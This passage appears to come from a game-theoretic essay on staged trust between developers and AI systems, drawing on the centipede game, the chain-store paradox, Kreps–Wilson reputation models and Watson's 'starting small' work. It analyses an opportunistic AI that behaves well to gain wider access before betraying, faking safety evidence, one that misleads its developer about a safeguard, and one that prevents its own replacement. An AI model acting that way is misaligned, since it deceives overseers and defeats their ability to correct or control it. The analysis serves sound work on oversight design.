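The same thing can happen in the four-move example when the AI gets 10 instead of 32 by exploiting the widest access, even though backward induction then leads to cooperation throughout. Suppose the AI expects the human to take at move 1. If the human passes instead, the AI may decide that this human is unpredictable and might take at move 3, even though passing there would bring the human 64. If the AI puts the chance of another pass below 1 in 3, it does better to take 8 at once. A human who foresees this takes at move 1 and gets 4. Both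 have acted rationally, even though the AI would have had no reason to betray the human at move 4. So removing the incentive for the final betrayal may not secure trust if either side treats the other's first act of trust as a sign of bad judgment.

Binmore holds that the right interpretation of such conditionals depends on the context, which the formal models leave out. In practice, an AI whose developer widens its access will often know a good deal about why. The developer may have published its plan or be under pressure from competitors. Either would make the wider access less surprising and give the AI some basis for predicting when the developer will widen it again.

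Other theorists keep Aumann's conclusion by asking players to assume only that everyone will be rational from now on. Each move then works like the start of a new game, and the AI doesn't have to explain why the human passed. This avoids the contradiction that Reny and Bicchieri found. But the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the assumption becomes less natural when surprises are frequent or systematic. In a relationship with forty alternating stages, if the human had passed nineteen times, the AI would have to treat those passes as irrelevant to predicting the human's twentieth move.

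### A proof without unreached moves

Aumann's 1998 proof for the centipede game avoids the argument about "if", because it requires players to be rational only at moves that play reaches. Aumann calls this material rationality. It is enough for backward induction in the centipede game, but a counterexample in the 1995 paper shows that it is not enough in every game.

The proof does require players to use what they learn when their turn comes. One of Aumann's examples, adapted here to the four-move game, shows why. Before play, the AI considers two possibilities: the human will pass at move 1 and take at move 3, or the human will take at move 1 but would have passed at move 3. At this point, a plan to honour trust at move 2 looks defensible because it would earn the AI 32 in the second case. But the AI will reach move 2 only in the first case, where honouring trust earns it 4 instead of 8.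 If rationality depended only on what the AI knew before play, this plan would count as rational and the theorem would fail. Aumann therefore judges each choice by what the player knows when making it. Aumann also says the proof is long because mistakes are easy to make in this area, and admits to having made them more than once.

Rabinowicz likewise limits the defence of backward induction to "BI-terminating" games, such as the centipede game, in which the backward-induction move at every turn is to end the game. Rational players stop before anything has shaken their confidence in one another, so the defence depends less on that confidence surviving every surprise. Broome and Rabinowicz (1999), in *Backwards induction in the centipede game*, concluded that the backward induction argument is valid for centipede games and that play ends at the first move.

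The argument may well be valid, but it starts from a very demanding assumption. Aumann's theorem allows a rational player to weigh probabilities and maximise expected payoff, but it requires knowledge to be absolute certainty, which is stronger than belief with probability 1. People don't have that certainty about how an AI reasons, and an AI can't be certain that a tired manager will think four moves ahead.

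### Weaker and stronger belief

Elchanan Ben-Porath's 1997 analysis replaces unshakeable certainty of rationality with a weaker assumption. Players begin by assigning probability 1 to one another's rationality, to one another's belief in it, and so on, but they may believe anything after an event to which they assigned probability 0. *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, a survey by Dekel and Gul, compares Ben-Porath's result with others in a group that seem to contradict one another.

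Backward induction does not follow from Ben-Porath's weaker assumption. In the four-move example, play can end at move 1, 2 or 3. If the AI was certain that the human would take at move 1 and the human passes instead, the assumption does not restrict what the AI expects next. It may expect another pass, and so pass at move 2 itself. A human who thinks the chance of this is more than 1 in 7 does better to pass at move 1. But the human is certain that the AI is rational and would take at move 4, and therefore takes 16 at move 3. Trust can last for two moves, but the human never grants the widest access.

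Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002) introduced a stronger kind of belief, which they call strong belief, that restores backward induction. As Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012) define it, a player strongly believes something if they give it probability 1 for as long as it is consistent with what they have observed. When the human passes, an AI that strongly believes the human is rational looks for a rational explanation.

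If the human passes at move 1, the AI can explain this in two ways. The human might expect the AI to pass at both of its turns, but passing at move 4 would be irrational for the AI. The AI therefore concludes that the human expects it to pass only at move 2 and plans to take at move 3, so it takes at move 2. A human who strongly believes that the AI would reason this way takes at move 1. Battigalli and Siniscalchi give conditions of this kind that are sufficient for the backward-induction outcome in almost all games of perfect information.

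Catonini and Penta (2024), in *Backward Induction Reasoning beyond Backward Induction*, distinguish backward induction, which treats a surprising move as a mistake, from forward induction, which treats it as purposeful. Strong belief is an example of forward induction. In the four-move example, the AI takes at move 2 under either interpretation, because a human who made one mistake and a human with a plan will both take at move 3. The AI has reason to wait only if it doubts that the human looks ahead.

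An AI that changes its view of the human's preferences, rather than of the human's rationality, may still end up at backward induction. Perea (2004), in *Minimal Belief Revision leads to Backward Induction*, showed that players still reach backward induction if they keep believing in one another's rationality and revise their beliefs about one another's preferences as little as possible. How often real players believe in one another's rationality seems to depend on the game. In a laboratory study by the economist Yun Wang, players held this belief less often in a standard centipede game than in a version with a constant total payoff.

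### An AI that doubts human foresight

An opportunistic AI can decide what to do at move 2 without resolving any of this, by following Rosenthal's advice and putting a probability on each later choice. If it thinks there is more than a 1 in 7 chance that people will keep trusting it without thinking about the end, it has good reason to honour trust for now.

The required chance falls as the final prize grows. If the widest access were worth 320 to the AI instead of 32, a chance of just over 1 percent would be enough. A larger final prize therefore makes an opportunistic AI more patient as well as more dangerous. The AI is most willing to behave well early on when the last stage offers it the most, so its early good conduct is a poor sign of what it will do in that stage.

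These doubts don't affect the AI's choice at move 4. Binmore, Reny, Bicchieri and Stalnaker all question what players would believe about later choices, and there are none after move 4. Ben-Porath's weaker assumption changes where play can stop, but the AI still takes if play reaches move 4.

The human faces a similar puzzle at move 3, because backward induction did not predict the AI's pass at move 2 either. To justify passing again, the human needs more than a 1 in 7 chance that the AI will honour trust at move 4. If the AI passed at move 2 because it doubted the human's foresight, it will take at move 4. The pass is encouraging only if the AI didn't notice what it could gain or doesn't want it. A more capable AI is less likely to have missed the gain, so a hopeful human must rely more on the AI's motives.

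A human who expects an opportunistic AI to wait does best to pass at move 1 and take at move 3, earning 16 instead of 4. This works only if the AI expects the human to go further. If a developer credibly announces that it will never grant the widest access, an opportunistic AI knows the human will stop at move 3. The AI then has no reason to wait, because it gets 8 by exploiting its access at move 2 and only 4 by honouring trust. The announcement protects the developer from betrayal at move 4 but could prompt an earlier one at move 2, unless the first grant of access is small enough that the AI would gain less than 4 by exploiting it.

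## Reputation when the AI's motives are unknown

A human who is 95 percent sure that an AI is opportunistic can still have good reason to grant it some access. Similarly, economists working on a puzzle about chain stores in the early 1980s found that slight doubt about another player's motives can stop trust from unravelling, though it does much less to prevent endgame defection.

### The chain-store paradox

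The economist Reinhard Selten set out the puzzle in 1978. Suppose a chain store has a branch in each of twenty towns. One town at a time, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival opens, the chain can accept the competition or fight it by cutting prices until both lose money. The chain gets 2 in a town where the rival stays out, 0 where it accepts a rival and −1 where it fights. A rival gets 0 by staying out, 0.5 if the chain accepts it and −0.5 if the chain fights.

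In the twentieth town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it will accept the rival there. Fighting in the nineteenth town can't change that, so the chain accepts the rival there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every rival opens without a fight. Still, it seems obvious that the chain should fight the first few rivals to deter the rest, and Selten did not expect even well-informed people to accept every rival. He looked for the explanation in the limits of human reasoning.

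Rosenthal thought the trouble lay in the players' certainty about one another. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, turned that idea into a model in which the rivals assign a small probability to the chain being "strong", meaning that it prefers fighting to accepting a rival. A strong chain always fights. A weak chain, which has the payoffs above, can fight to pass for a strong one. If it accepts a rival, everyone learns that it is weak, and it earns nothing in the remaining towns.

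A rival stays out if the probability that the chain is strong exceeds a threshold, which is 1/2 in the last town, 1/4 in the town before, 1/8 in the one before that, and so on. If rivals initially put this probability at 1 in 10, they stay out while at least four towns remain, because the threshold with four towns left is 1/16. Even a probability of 1 in 1,000 keeps them out until about ten towns remain. Well before that point, even a weak chain would fight any rival that opened, and rivals stay out because they know this.

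An AI would want a reputation for honouring trust rather than for aggression, but it could build one the same way, by giving up a small gain early for a larger one later. Kreps and Wilson also found that the equilibrium is the same whether the chain faces many rivals once each or one rival many times, as long as later rivals see what happened earlier. Likewise, an AI that works for thousands of companies has a single reputation to protect only if those companies hear about its misconduct elsewhere.

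### Cooperation until near the end

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, applied the idea to a game closer to staged trust. Suppose the human thinks there is a small probability δ that the AI can play only tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the human's previous move. Otherwise the AI has the ordinary payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. The number of rounds in which either side defects then has an upper limit that depends on δ and the payoffs but not on the length of the game, so in a long enough game the two cooperate in almost every round.

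This holds in every sequential equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player makes the best choice at every point given their beliefs, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities they assign as new evidence arrives, wherever the rule applies.

The proof depends on what an opportunistic AI loses when it first departs from tit-for-tat. The departure reveals that the AI has ordinary payoffs, so by backward induction both sides defect in every later round. The human can cooperate until the AI first defects and defect from then on. This strategy earns the reward for mutual cooperation in every round against a tit-for-tat partner, and against an opportunist the human is exploited in at most one round. With many rounds left, even a small δ makes it worthwhile for the human to go on cooperating, and so for the AI to keep imitating tit-for-tat.

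With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the formula guarantees that an opportunistic AI plays tit-for-tat while more than 6/δ + 2 rounds remain. That is 62 rounds if δ is 10 percent and 602 if it is 1 percent. Kreps and colleagues note that their limits are loose. With one set of payoffs, the limit allows defection in the last ten rounds even when the partner is certain to play tit-for-tat, although defection should occur only in the last round. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model in the laboratory and found that it predicted behaviour well.

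Cooperation can occur even when the human knows that the AI is opportunistic, as long as the AI is not sure that the human knows. The AI then plays tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving the human, and the human acts deceived because the human gains more that way than by exposing the AI. The same thing can happen when the AI knows that the human knows, as long as the human is unsure of that. Cooperation requires only that, at some level, one side is unsure what the other knows. A developer that found out its model was opportunistic could therefore get more good work from it by keeping quiet, which is a bad incentive if the final betrayal would be serious.

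The kind of unusual motive the AI might have matters more. A tit-for-tat player follows a pattern across rounds. Kreps and colleagues also considered a player who, in any single round, would rather cooperate than defect if the partner cooperates. If only the AI might be like this, and everyone knows that the human has ordinary payoffs, both defect throughout. The human will defect in the last round whatever happens, so an AI that prefers only mutual cooperation defects there too. Its unusual preference never shows, and the game unravels as before. Staged trust avoids this problem because the players take turns. At move 3 of the four-move example, the human acts before the AI, so a faithful AI then has some trust to honour.

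If each side thinks the other might enjoy mutual cooperation, they can cooperate until the last few rounds, but only if each expects the other to do so. But in Kreps and Wilson's second model, the chain and a single rival each want to look strong, and both may keep fighting at a loss in the hope that the other gives in first. Mutual uncertainty between a developer and an AI could therefore help or harm them, depending on whether each wants to seem cooperative or tough.

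### Thresholds in the four-move example

In the four-move example, let p be the human's initial probability that the AI is faithful. A faithful AI passes at both of its moves. Its payoff from taking at move 2 must be less than 4, so that passing is its best choice even when the human will stop at move 3. An opportunistic AI has the payoffs in the original table, so it always takes at move 4.

At move 3, the human gets 16 by taking. Passing brings 64 if the AI is faithful and 8 if it is opportunistic. If the human still believes at this point that the AI is faithful with probability p, passing is at least as good as taking when

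64p + 8(1 − p) ≥ 16, or p ≥ 1/7 (about 14.3 percent).

If p is above 1/7 from the start, an opportunistic AI can pass at move 2 knowing that the human will pass at move 3. It then gets 32 at move 4 instead of 8 at move 2. Faithful and opportunistic AIs both pass at move 2, which game theorists call pooling, so the human learns nothing from the pass and the human's estimate stays at p. The human also passes at move 1, expecting 8 + 56p, which is more than 16. Both players therefore pass for the first three moves, and every opportunistic AI betrays the human at the fourth.

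When the human's belief that the AI is faithful is below 1/7, neither always passing nor always taking at move 2 is the best strategy for an opportunistic AI. If it always passed, the human's belief would stay below 1/7 and the human would take at move 3, leaving the AI with 4 when it could have had 8 by taking. If it always took, a pass would prove that the AI was faithful, so the human would pass at move 3, and an opportunistic AI would have done better to pass and collect 32.

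In equilibrium, the opportunistic AI therefore passes with some probability q. This probability has to be such that a pass raises the human's belief to exactly 1/7, where passing and taking at move 3 are equally good. Bayes' rule gives

p / (p + (1 − p)q) = 1/7, so q = 6p / (1 − p).

The human must pass at move 3 with probability 1/7, which we found earlier makes the AI's two choices equally good. The human's belief is also 1/7, but only by coincidence, since the passing probability comes from the AI's payoffs and the belief comes from the human's payoffs. If the human passed more often, every opportunistic AI would pass at move 2, and the human's belief would drop below the level that justifies passing.

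At move 1, the human expects the AI to pass with total probability p + (1 − p)q, which equals 7p. After a pass, the human can take 16. After a betrayal, the human gets 2. Trusting the AI at move 1 is at least as good as stopping there when

16 × 7p + 2(1 − 7p) ≥ 4, or p ≥ 1/49 (about 2 percent).

If p is 5 percent, 50 out of 1,000 AIs are faithful. Of the 950 opportunists, 650 take at move 2 and 300 pass. The human now faces 350 AIs that have behaved well, of which 1 in 7 is faithful. The human stops at move 3 with 300 of them and grants the widest access to the remaining 50. About 43 of those 50 betray the human and about 7 do not. On average the human gets 6.9, compared with 4 for never trusting any AI.

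Differences in patience among opportunistic AIs can produce these numbers without any AI choosing at random, provided the human can't tell how patient a particular AI is.

| Initial chance that the AI is faithful | Human at move 1 | Opportunistic AI at move 2 | Human at move 3 | Human's expected payoff | Opportunistic AI's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/49 | Takes | – | – | 4 | 1 |
| Between 1/49 and 1/7 | Passes | Passes with probability 6p/(1 − p) | Passes with probability 1/7 | 2 + 98p | 8 |
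| Above 1/7 | Passes | Passes | Passes | 8 + 56p | 32 |

The human's payoff rises smoothly with p, but the opportunistic AI's payoff jumps from 1 to 8 and then to 32. When the human's belief is close to a threshold, an opportunistic AI gains a lot by seeming slightly more trustworthy, for example through a reassuring interview or a good safety test result. The human then has the most reason to ask whether the AI could have faked the evidence.

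Longer games need even less initial trust. If two more moves follow the same pattern, with shares doubling each time, the threshold at move 1 falls by another factor of seven, to 1 in 343. With forty moves it is about 1 in 80 quadrillion. That figure reflects the model more than it describes AI, because it assumes that both players calculate perfectly and that the AI cares enough about a prize dozens of moves away. Still, very little doubt about the AI's motives is enough to stop cooperation from unravelling in the model.

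The extra moves also delay the point at which the human learns anything. With p at 5 percent in the six-move version, the threshold at move 3 is only 1/49, so the human will pass there without further reassurance, and opportunistic AIs all pass at move 2. They begin to reveal themselves at move 4, when the stakes are four times as high as at move 2.

### When the last betrayal is catastrophic

The human in these calculations can afford to be wrong, because a betrayal at move 4 still leaves them with 8. Suppose it leaves them with −1000 instead, while the AI's payoffs stay the same. Passing at move 3 is now worthwhile only if

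64p − 1000(1 − p) ≥ 16, or p ≥ 1016/1064 (about 95.5 percent).

Below that level, an opportunistic AI again mixes at move 2, but now a pass has to raise the human's belief all the way to 95.5 percent. The total probability of a pass is therefore p/0.955, or about 1.047p, and trust at move 1 is worthwhile when

16 × 1.047p + 2(1 − 1.047p) ≥ 4, or p ≥ 13.6 percent.

The two thresholds are far apart because the human can still stop at move 3. Even if the loss at move 4 were unlimited, the threshold at move 1 would rise only to 1/7, or 14.3 percent. The move 1 threshold stays this low only if the first betrayal is mild. If the AI could also leave the human with −1000 at move 2, the human would need a probability of about 94.4 percent before granting any access.

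The larger loss changes what the human can learn from good conduct at move 2. In the following comparison, the human knows that half of 1,000 AIs are faithful.

| | Final betrayal leaves the human with 8 | Final betrayal leaves the human with −1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic AIs that take at move 2 | 0 | 476 |
| Opportunistic AIs that pass at move 2 | 500 | 24 |
| Human's belief that an AI is faithful after it passes | 50% | 95.5% |
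| AIs that then get the widest access | All | 1 in 7 |
| Betrayals at move 4 | 500 | About 3 |
| Faithful AIs that get the widest access | 500 | About 71 |
| Human's average payoff | 36 | 9.3 |

When a human is reluctant to grant the widest access, an opportunistic AI has less to gain by waiting, so most opportunistic AIs commit a small betrayal early and take the 8. The AIs that remain are nearly all faithful. But the human suffers 476 small betrayals, and about 429 of the 500 faithful AIs never get the widest access, which they would have used well.

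It also works only if the AI believes that the human is reluctant. If competition pushes a developer to grant the widest access to any model with a good record, and the model knows this, then opportunistic AIs all pass at move 2, the developer learns nothing from the record, and its average payoff is −468. Even a developer that greatly fears catastrophe learns nothing from early conduct if its model expects it to go ahead regardless.

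Overconfidence is dangerous for a similar reason. If the human thinks that half of all AIs are faithful when only a fifth are, a pass still raises the human's belief that the AI is faithful to 95.5 percent, but the true figure is about 84 percent. The human then puts the risk of catastrophe from granting the widest access at less than one in 20, when it is nearly one in six.

In this version, a human who could commit to never granting the widest access would eliminate the risk of catastrophe and lower the average payoff only from 9.3 to 9. Every opportunistic AI would betray the human at move 2, and the human would take 16 at move 3 with every faithful one. When the final betrayal is mild, the same commitment lowers the average payoff from 36 to 9.

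### The false friend

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studies the decision to trust someone whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. People become credible by regularly giving accurate and valuable information or by doing useful work. This can sustain a long relationship without a binding contract, but at some point a person may benefit from exploiting the reputation. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, point out that an enemy therefore has an incentive to behave like a friend to get better opportunities later.

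Suppose an AI advises a company on choosing suppliers and secretly favours one of them. A lie would end the company's trust in it, and that trust is worth 10 to the AI in future influence. The AI therefore tells the truth about a small contract, where a lie would gain it 2, but lies about a large one, where a lie would gain it 15. The company was right to follow its accurate advice on the small contracts, but that accuracy was no evidence of how the AI would advise on a large one. If the company plans to replace the AI soon, the AI has less future influence to lose, so it will lie for a smaller gain.

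Salonen and Wiberg describe a case with five terms of office. In each term, a board can appoint a safe candidate, who brings it 0.5, or an efficient one, who can follow a good policy that brings it 1 or a bad policy that brings it nothing. The board thinks there is a 1 in 3 chance that the efficient candidate prefers the good policy. For a single term, it would choose the safe candidate, since the efficient one would bring it only 1/3 on average. With five terms, it appoints the efficient candidate for each of the first four. A candidate who prefers the bad policy follows the good one for three terms, follows it with probability 1/2 in the fourth, and switches to the bad one in the fifth.

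The board does well even if the candidate is a pretender. Over the five terms, it gets 3.875 on average from a pretender it can't identify, compared with 2.5 if it had known the truth and appointed the safe candidate every time. Salonen and Wiberg conclude that the board should be glad not to know, and that a sufficiently attractive job can keep a potential revolutionary quiet for a long time without changing that person's beliefs. The same would be true of an opportunistic AI if the worst it could do in the last term was its job badly, but not if it could use that term to make sure that nobody ever replaced it.

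Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study the use of secret intelligence sources, observe that trust-building typically comes before exploitation in models of this kind. But a bad adviser may switch between the two if honest advisers also make mistakes. Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) describes a version of Sobel's game by Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque in which advisers have imperfect information. A bad adviser in that game sometimes tells the truth to build its reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it. One lie need not end the relationship, because a false statement may be an honest error. AI systems also make honest errors, so an opportunistic AI might be able to exploit its reputation a little at a time.

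Sobel's model, like Bénabou and Laroque's, assumes that a good adviser always tells the truth. Morris drops that assumption and finds that a good adviser may lie. His example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad way to fight racism. Saying so would make the policy maker more likely to think the scientist is racist and to discount the scientist's later advice. A scientist who cares only about good policy may therefore recommend affirmative action now to have influence later. If these concerns about reputation are strong enough, the advice carries no information.

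A faithful AI could be in the same position if its developer asked whether a safeguard on the AI was unnecessary. An opportunistic AI would say yes, so a faithful AI that believed the safeguard was unnecessary would look opportunistic if it said so. It might instead recommend keeping the safeguard to protect its influence over more important decisions. The developer would then waste effort on a useless safeguard and, if it found out, would also learn that the AI was willing to mislead it.

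Morris's formula for the last period, when nobody has a reputation left to protect, shows roughly how much suspicion weakens such advice. Suppose the safeguard is equally likely to be useful or useless, a faithful AI judges correctly 90 percent of the time, and the developer thinks the AI is as likely to be faithful as not. If the AI calls the safeguard useful, the developer can be 90 percent sure that it is useful, because only a faithful AI would say so. If the AI calls it useless, the developer can be only about 63 percent sure that it is useless.

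### What a clean record can show

Good conduct multiplies the odds that an AI is faithful by 1/q, where q is the probability that an opportunistic AI would have behaved equally well. With 5 percent initial trust and a mild final betrayal, q is about 0.32, so good conduct at move 2 roughly triples the odds, from 19 to 1 against to about 6 to 1 against. With 50 percent initial trust and a catastrophic final betrayal, q is less than 0.05, and the odds rise from even to 21 to 1 in favor. When the types pool, every opportunistic AI would also have behaved well, so q is 1 and the odds don't change, no matter how many tasks the AI completes cleanly.

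Good conduct can't lower the odds that the AI is faithful in this model, because a faithful AI always behaves well. The human would therefore be wrong to treat an AI's helpfulness as a sign of a plot. If faithful and unfaithful AIs behave alike, which is called pooling, it is reasonable for the human to keep the same estimate however long the record becomes. Kreps and Wilson make a similar assumption in the chain-store game, ruling out equilibria in which fighting makes rivals think the chain is weaker.

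How much a record reveals also depends on the AI's patience. Kreps and Wilson found that a weak chain that cares little enough about later towns accepts the first rival, which reveals that it is weak. In the four-move example, an opportunistic AI that is sure of access at move 4 still takes 8 at move 2 if it values later payoffs at less than a quarter of present ones. It does the same if it thinks the developer is more than 75% likely to replace it before move 4 and it doesn't care what happens afterward. When opportunistic AIs are this impatient, a pass at move 2 is strong evidence that an AI is faithful. But if the developer does replace the model, this evidence is about a system that will never have the widest access. And an AI that wants a successor with similar goals to gain power, like the one in Bostrom's example, has a reason to be patient even if it will soon be replaced.

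Morris separates two benefits to a decision maker of watching an adviser's early conduct. The discipline effect is that a bad adviser behaves better to protect its reputation, and the sorting effect is that early conduct can reveal which advisers are bad. In the four-move example, more discipline means less sorting. If the final betrayal is mild and initial trust is above 1/7, discipline is perfect at move 2 and there is no sorting. If the final betrayal is catastrophic, most opportunistic AIs reveal themselves because the human's reluctance has weakened their reason to behave. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, found an intermediate case in a model where the players also choose the stakes. There, the biased side behaves well just often enough to keep the other side sharing information.

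A developer can have an excellent record of useful work from its AI but very little evidence about the AI's motives. The record shows what the AI can do and how often it makes mistakes it has no reason to make on purpose. It can also rule out opportunistic AIs that are too impatient or careless to wait, but not one that recognised each early opportunity to defect and expected a better one.

All of these models also assume that the AI sees from the start what it could gain by betrayal and that its motives stay the same. The first assumption fails for Bostrom's AI that wants to please its sponsor. Further training can also change an AI's motives, and the human's belief about the old version may then be a poor guide to the new one.

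## Starting small and raising the stakes

An opportunistic AI behaves well early on because it expects a larger prize later, and a human who controls its access has some influence over how fast that prize grows. Gradualism means starting a relationship with small stakes and raising them as the relationship goes well. This limits the damage from an early betrayal and, if the stakes rise slowly enough, can also lead untrustworthy partners to betray while little is at risk.

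### Dividing a large promise

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling imagined two parties who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did the same. Whoever pays first has to rely on the other's word, so neither may want to start. Schelling advised dividing the sum into many small contributions. If the two take turns until each has made 100 payments of $10,000, neither risks more than $10,000 at a time, and each can stop as soon as the other does.

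Whoever makes the last payment can still save $10,000 by cheating, and strict backward induction then rules out cooperation at every earlier step. But the temptation is a hundredth of what it was, so even a slight dislike of cheating outweighs it. A research-grant summary on Grantome describes the same practice in treaties on arms reductions and troop withdrawals. Countries usually reach these in phases, because a single huge agreement would be disastrous for a country that complied while the other cheated.

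An AI's access differs from these payments because it accumulates. Neither party can take back money that has gone to the Red Cross, so the gain from cheating never exceeds one payment. But an AI that receives control of a company's systems in a hundred small steps has full control after the last one and could exploit all of it at once. Small steps therefore protect the human from a final betrayal only if they cause an opportunistic AI to betray earlier.

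### When an opportunist waits

Let G(t) be what the AI gains by betraying the human at stage t, and suppose that betrayal ends the relationship. Let b be what the AI gets from honouring trust for one more stage, and let d be the weight it gives to a payoff at the next stage. This weight combines how much the AI cares about later payoffs with how likely it is to reach the next stage. The AI gets G(t) by betraying now, and b + d·G(t+1) by honouring trust now and betraying at the next stage. So it waits when

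b + d·G(t+1) ≥ G(t).

If b is 0 and d is 0.9, the AI waits whenever the prize grows by more than about 11 percent a stage, since 1/0.9 is about 1.11. If the prize always grows more slowly than that, the AI values every later prize less than the current one, so it betrays at the first stage. Raising the stakes quickly therefore keeps an opportunistic AI from revealing itself early, as it would if the stakes stayed flat or rose slowly.

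Exposing a patient opportunist takes a long time if the human also wants to grant a lot of access eventually. For b = 0, the table shows how many steps the human needs to raise the prize a hundredfold without giving the AI a reason to wait.

| Weight on the next stage (d) | The AI waits if the prize grows by more than | Steps needed for a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 233% a stage | 4 |
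| 0.5 | 100% a stage | 7 |
| 0.9 | 11% a stage | 44 |
| 0.99 | 1% a stage | 459 |

With monthly stages, 44 steps take less than four years and 459 take about 38 years.

The condition compares neighbouring stages, but a big jump further off can also make waiting worthwhile. Suppose the prizes at three stages in a row are 10, 10 and 30, and d is 0.9. Taking the first prize is worth 10, waiting one stage is worth 9, and waiting two is worth 24.3. A flat trial period therefore won't expose an untrustworthy AI if it knows that a big promotion will soon follow. With the same d, the trial would have to last at least 11 stages to expose the AI before a tripling of the prize.

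Rewarding an AI well for good conduct also hides opportunists, because it gives them more reason to wait. If the reward b is 5 percent of the current prize, an opportunistic AI waits when the prize grows by more than about 5.6 percent per stage, rather than 11 percent. If b is 10 percent, it is willing to wait even if the prize doesn't grow, and it may honour trust as long as another stage always follows. It would still take the prize at a known last stage.

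The derivation also assumes that the human notices every betrayal. If the human notices only half of them, the AI can betray now and still have an even chance of reaching the next prize. With b at 0 and d at 0.9, it then waits only if the prize more than doubles. Poor monitoring therefore leads the AI to betray earlier, but the human learns nothing from the half of betrayals that go unnoticed.

### What separates the types in Watson's models

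In *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999), the economist Joel Watson modelled a long-term partnership in which each side is unsure of the other's motives. The partners jointly set the stakes, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray. Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) describes the most efficient equilibria of such a partnership, in which the partners generally start small and good types can cooperate however pessimistic the two sides are about each other at first.

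*Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) studies a version closer to the human's position, because only one side's motives are in doubt. In each period, a principal chooses a level of trust between 0 and 1, and an agent then cooperates or betrays. Gains and losses are proportional to that level. Agents differ in how much they gain by betrayal, and the principal does not know which kind of agent it faces. An agent is good if betrayal is worth less to it than cooperating forever, and bad if betrayal is worth more. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, cooperating forever is worth ten years of benefits.

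Suppose the principal loses the equivalent of 90 years of benefits if the agent betrays it at full trust. If the principal could choose only full trust or none, it would need to be at least 90 percent sure that the agent was good. If it can also choose lower levels, some trust is worthwhile at any probability above zero that the agent is good, because the principal can start low enough that the early losses are small compared with the later gains.

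The types separate because the level rises slowly enough that bad agents lose by waiting. An agent whose gain from betrayal is worth 30 years of benefits will wait if the level grows by more than about 6.7 percent a year. The threshold is 3.3 percent for a gain worth 15 years and 0.9 percent for one worth 11. This is the same waiting condition as before, with b as the benefit of cooperating a little longer. The agents with the most to gain from betrayal therefore betray first. Those who remain are closer to being good and have more reason to wait, so the principal must raise the level more and more slowly to expose them. Employers and developers tend instead to promote faster as a good record grows.

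Fast separation also requires the principal to keep to an unattractive plan. In one equilibrium, every bad agent betrays in the first period because the stakes will rise too slowly afterward to be worth waiting for. If the agent cooperates in that period, the principal knows it is good and would like to go straight to full trust. But a bad agent that foresees this will cooperate in the first period and betray after the jump. To expose all the bad agents at once, the principal must be committed to withholding full trust from an agent already known to be good. The types therefore separate quickly in Watson's 2002 equilibria but more slowly in the 1999 one, which must hold even though the partners are free to revise their plan. In the 1999 model, the types also separate faster when both sides are uncertain than when only one is.

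If the principal can revise the plan, the starting level depends heavily on how much the principal would lose from a betrayal. As the periods become very short, Hua and Watson's equations give a starting level of q^(1 + rc), where q is the chance that the agent is good, r is the discount rate and c is the loss from a betrayal at full trust, measured in years of benefits. With a 1 in 3 chance of a good agent, a discount rate of 10 percent and a loss of one year's benefits, the principal starts at about 30 percent of full trust. If the chance is 1 in 5, the starting level falls to 17 percent. If the chance is 1 in 3 but the loss is 90 years' benefits, it falls to about 1/59,000 of full trust. A developer that fears catastrophe may have no useful task with stakes that low to give a capable AI.

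The principal sometimes prefers bad agents to reveal themselves late. Hua and Watson find that if the principal loses more from betrayal than any bad agent gains, with both measured in years of benefits, the principal would most like all of them to betray in the first period. If the principal loses less than any bad agent gains, it would prefer them to keep pretending until trust is at its highest, so that it can enjoy their good work in the meantime. Salonen and Wiberg's board was in the second position, as it was better off not knowing that its candidate was a pretender.

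Hua and Watson suggest venture capital as a real-world example. An investor releases money in rounds, and the entrepreneur either uses it productively or diverts it for private benefit. Their model implies that in industries that outsiders find hard to judge, first investments are smaller and companies wait longer before going public. They say this fits studies of staged financing.

All of these models describe relationships with no known last period. A good agent cooperates because the relationship is worth more to it than what it could gain by betrayal. Raising the stakes gradually can identify an AI that values the relationship, but that AI might still betray the human once it knew the relationship was ending.

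### Two experiments on gradual trust

In *Building rational cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) had 110 students play a two-round prisoner's dilemma 20 times each, always with a new partner, for 1,100 games in all. In each round, a player could take some points or give the partner three times as many. The points available to take always added up to 10 over the two rounds, but the split between the rounds varied at random.

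A selfish player gains from giving in round 1 only if it makes the partner sufficiently more likely to give in round 2. With 5 points in each round, the player gives up 5 points and receives 15 if the partner gives in return, so giving must raise the probability that the partner gives by at least 1/3. The table compares this requirement with what the students did. The joint payoff could range from 20, if both always took, to 60, if both always gave.

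| Points to take in rounds 1 and 2 | Required rise in the partner's chance of giving | Gave in round 1 | Gave in round 2 | Average joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | Impossible | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 7 and 3 | 78 points | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 5 and 5 | 33 points | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 4 and 6 | 22 points | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 3 and 7 | 14 points | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 1 and 9 | 4 points | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

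The more the stakes rose from round 1 to round 2, the more the students cooperated in round 1 and the less they cooperated in round 2. In 232 of the games with something at stake in each round, both players gave in round 1. Both gave again in round 2 in only 26 of these games, and both took in 127. Joint payoffs were highest when the second stakes were between one and a half and two times the first. Above that range, a player gives up so few points by giving in round 1 that the other player learns little about them, and most of the points are in round 2, when people rarely give.

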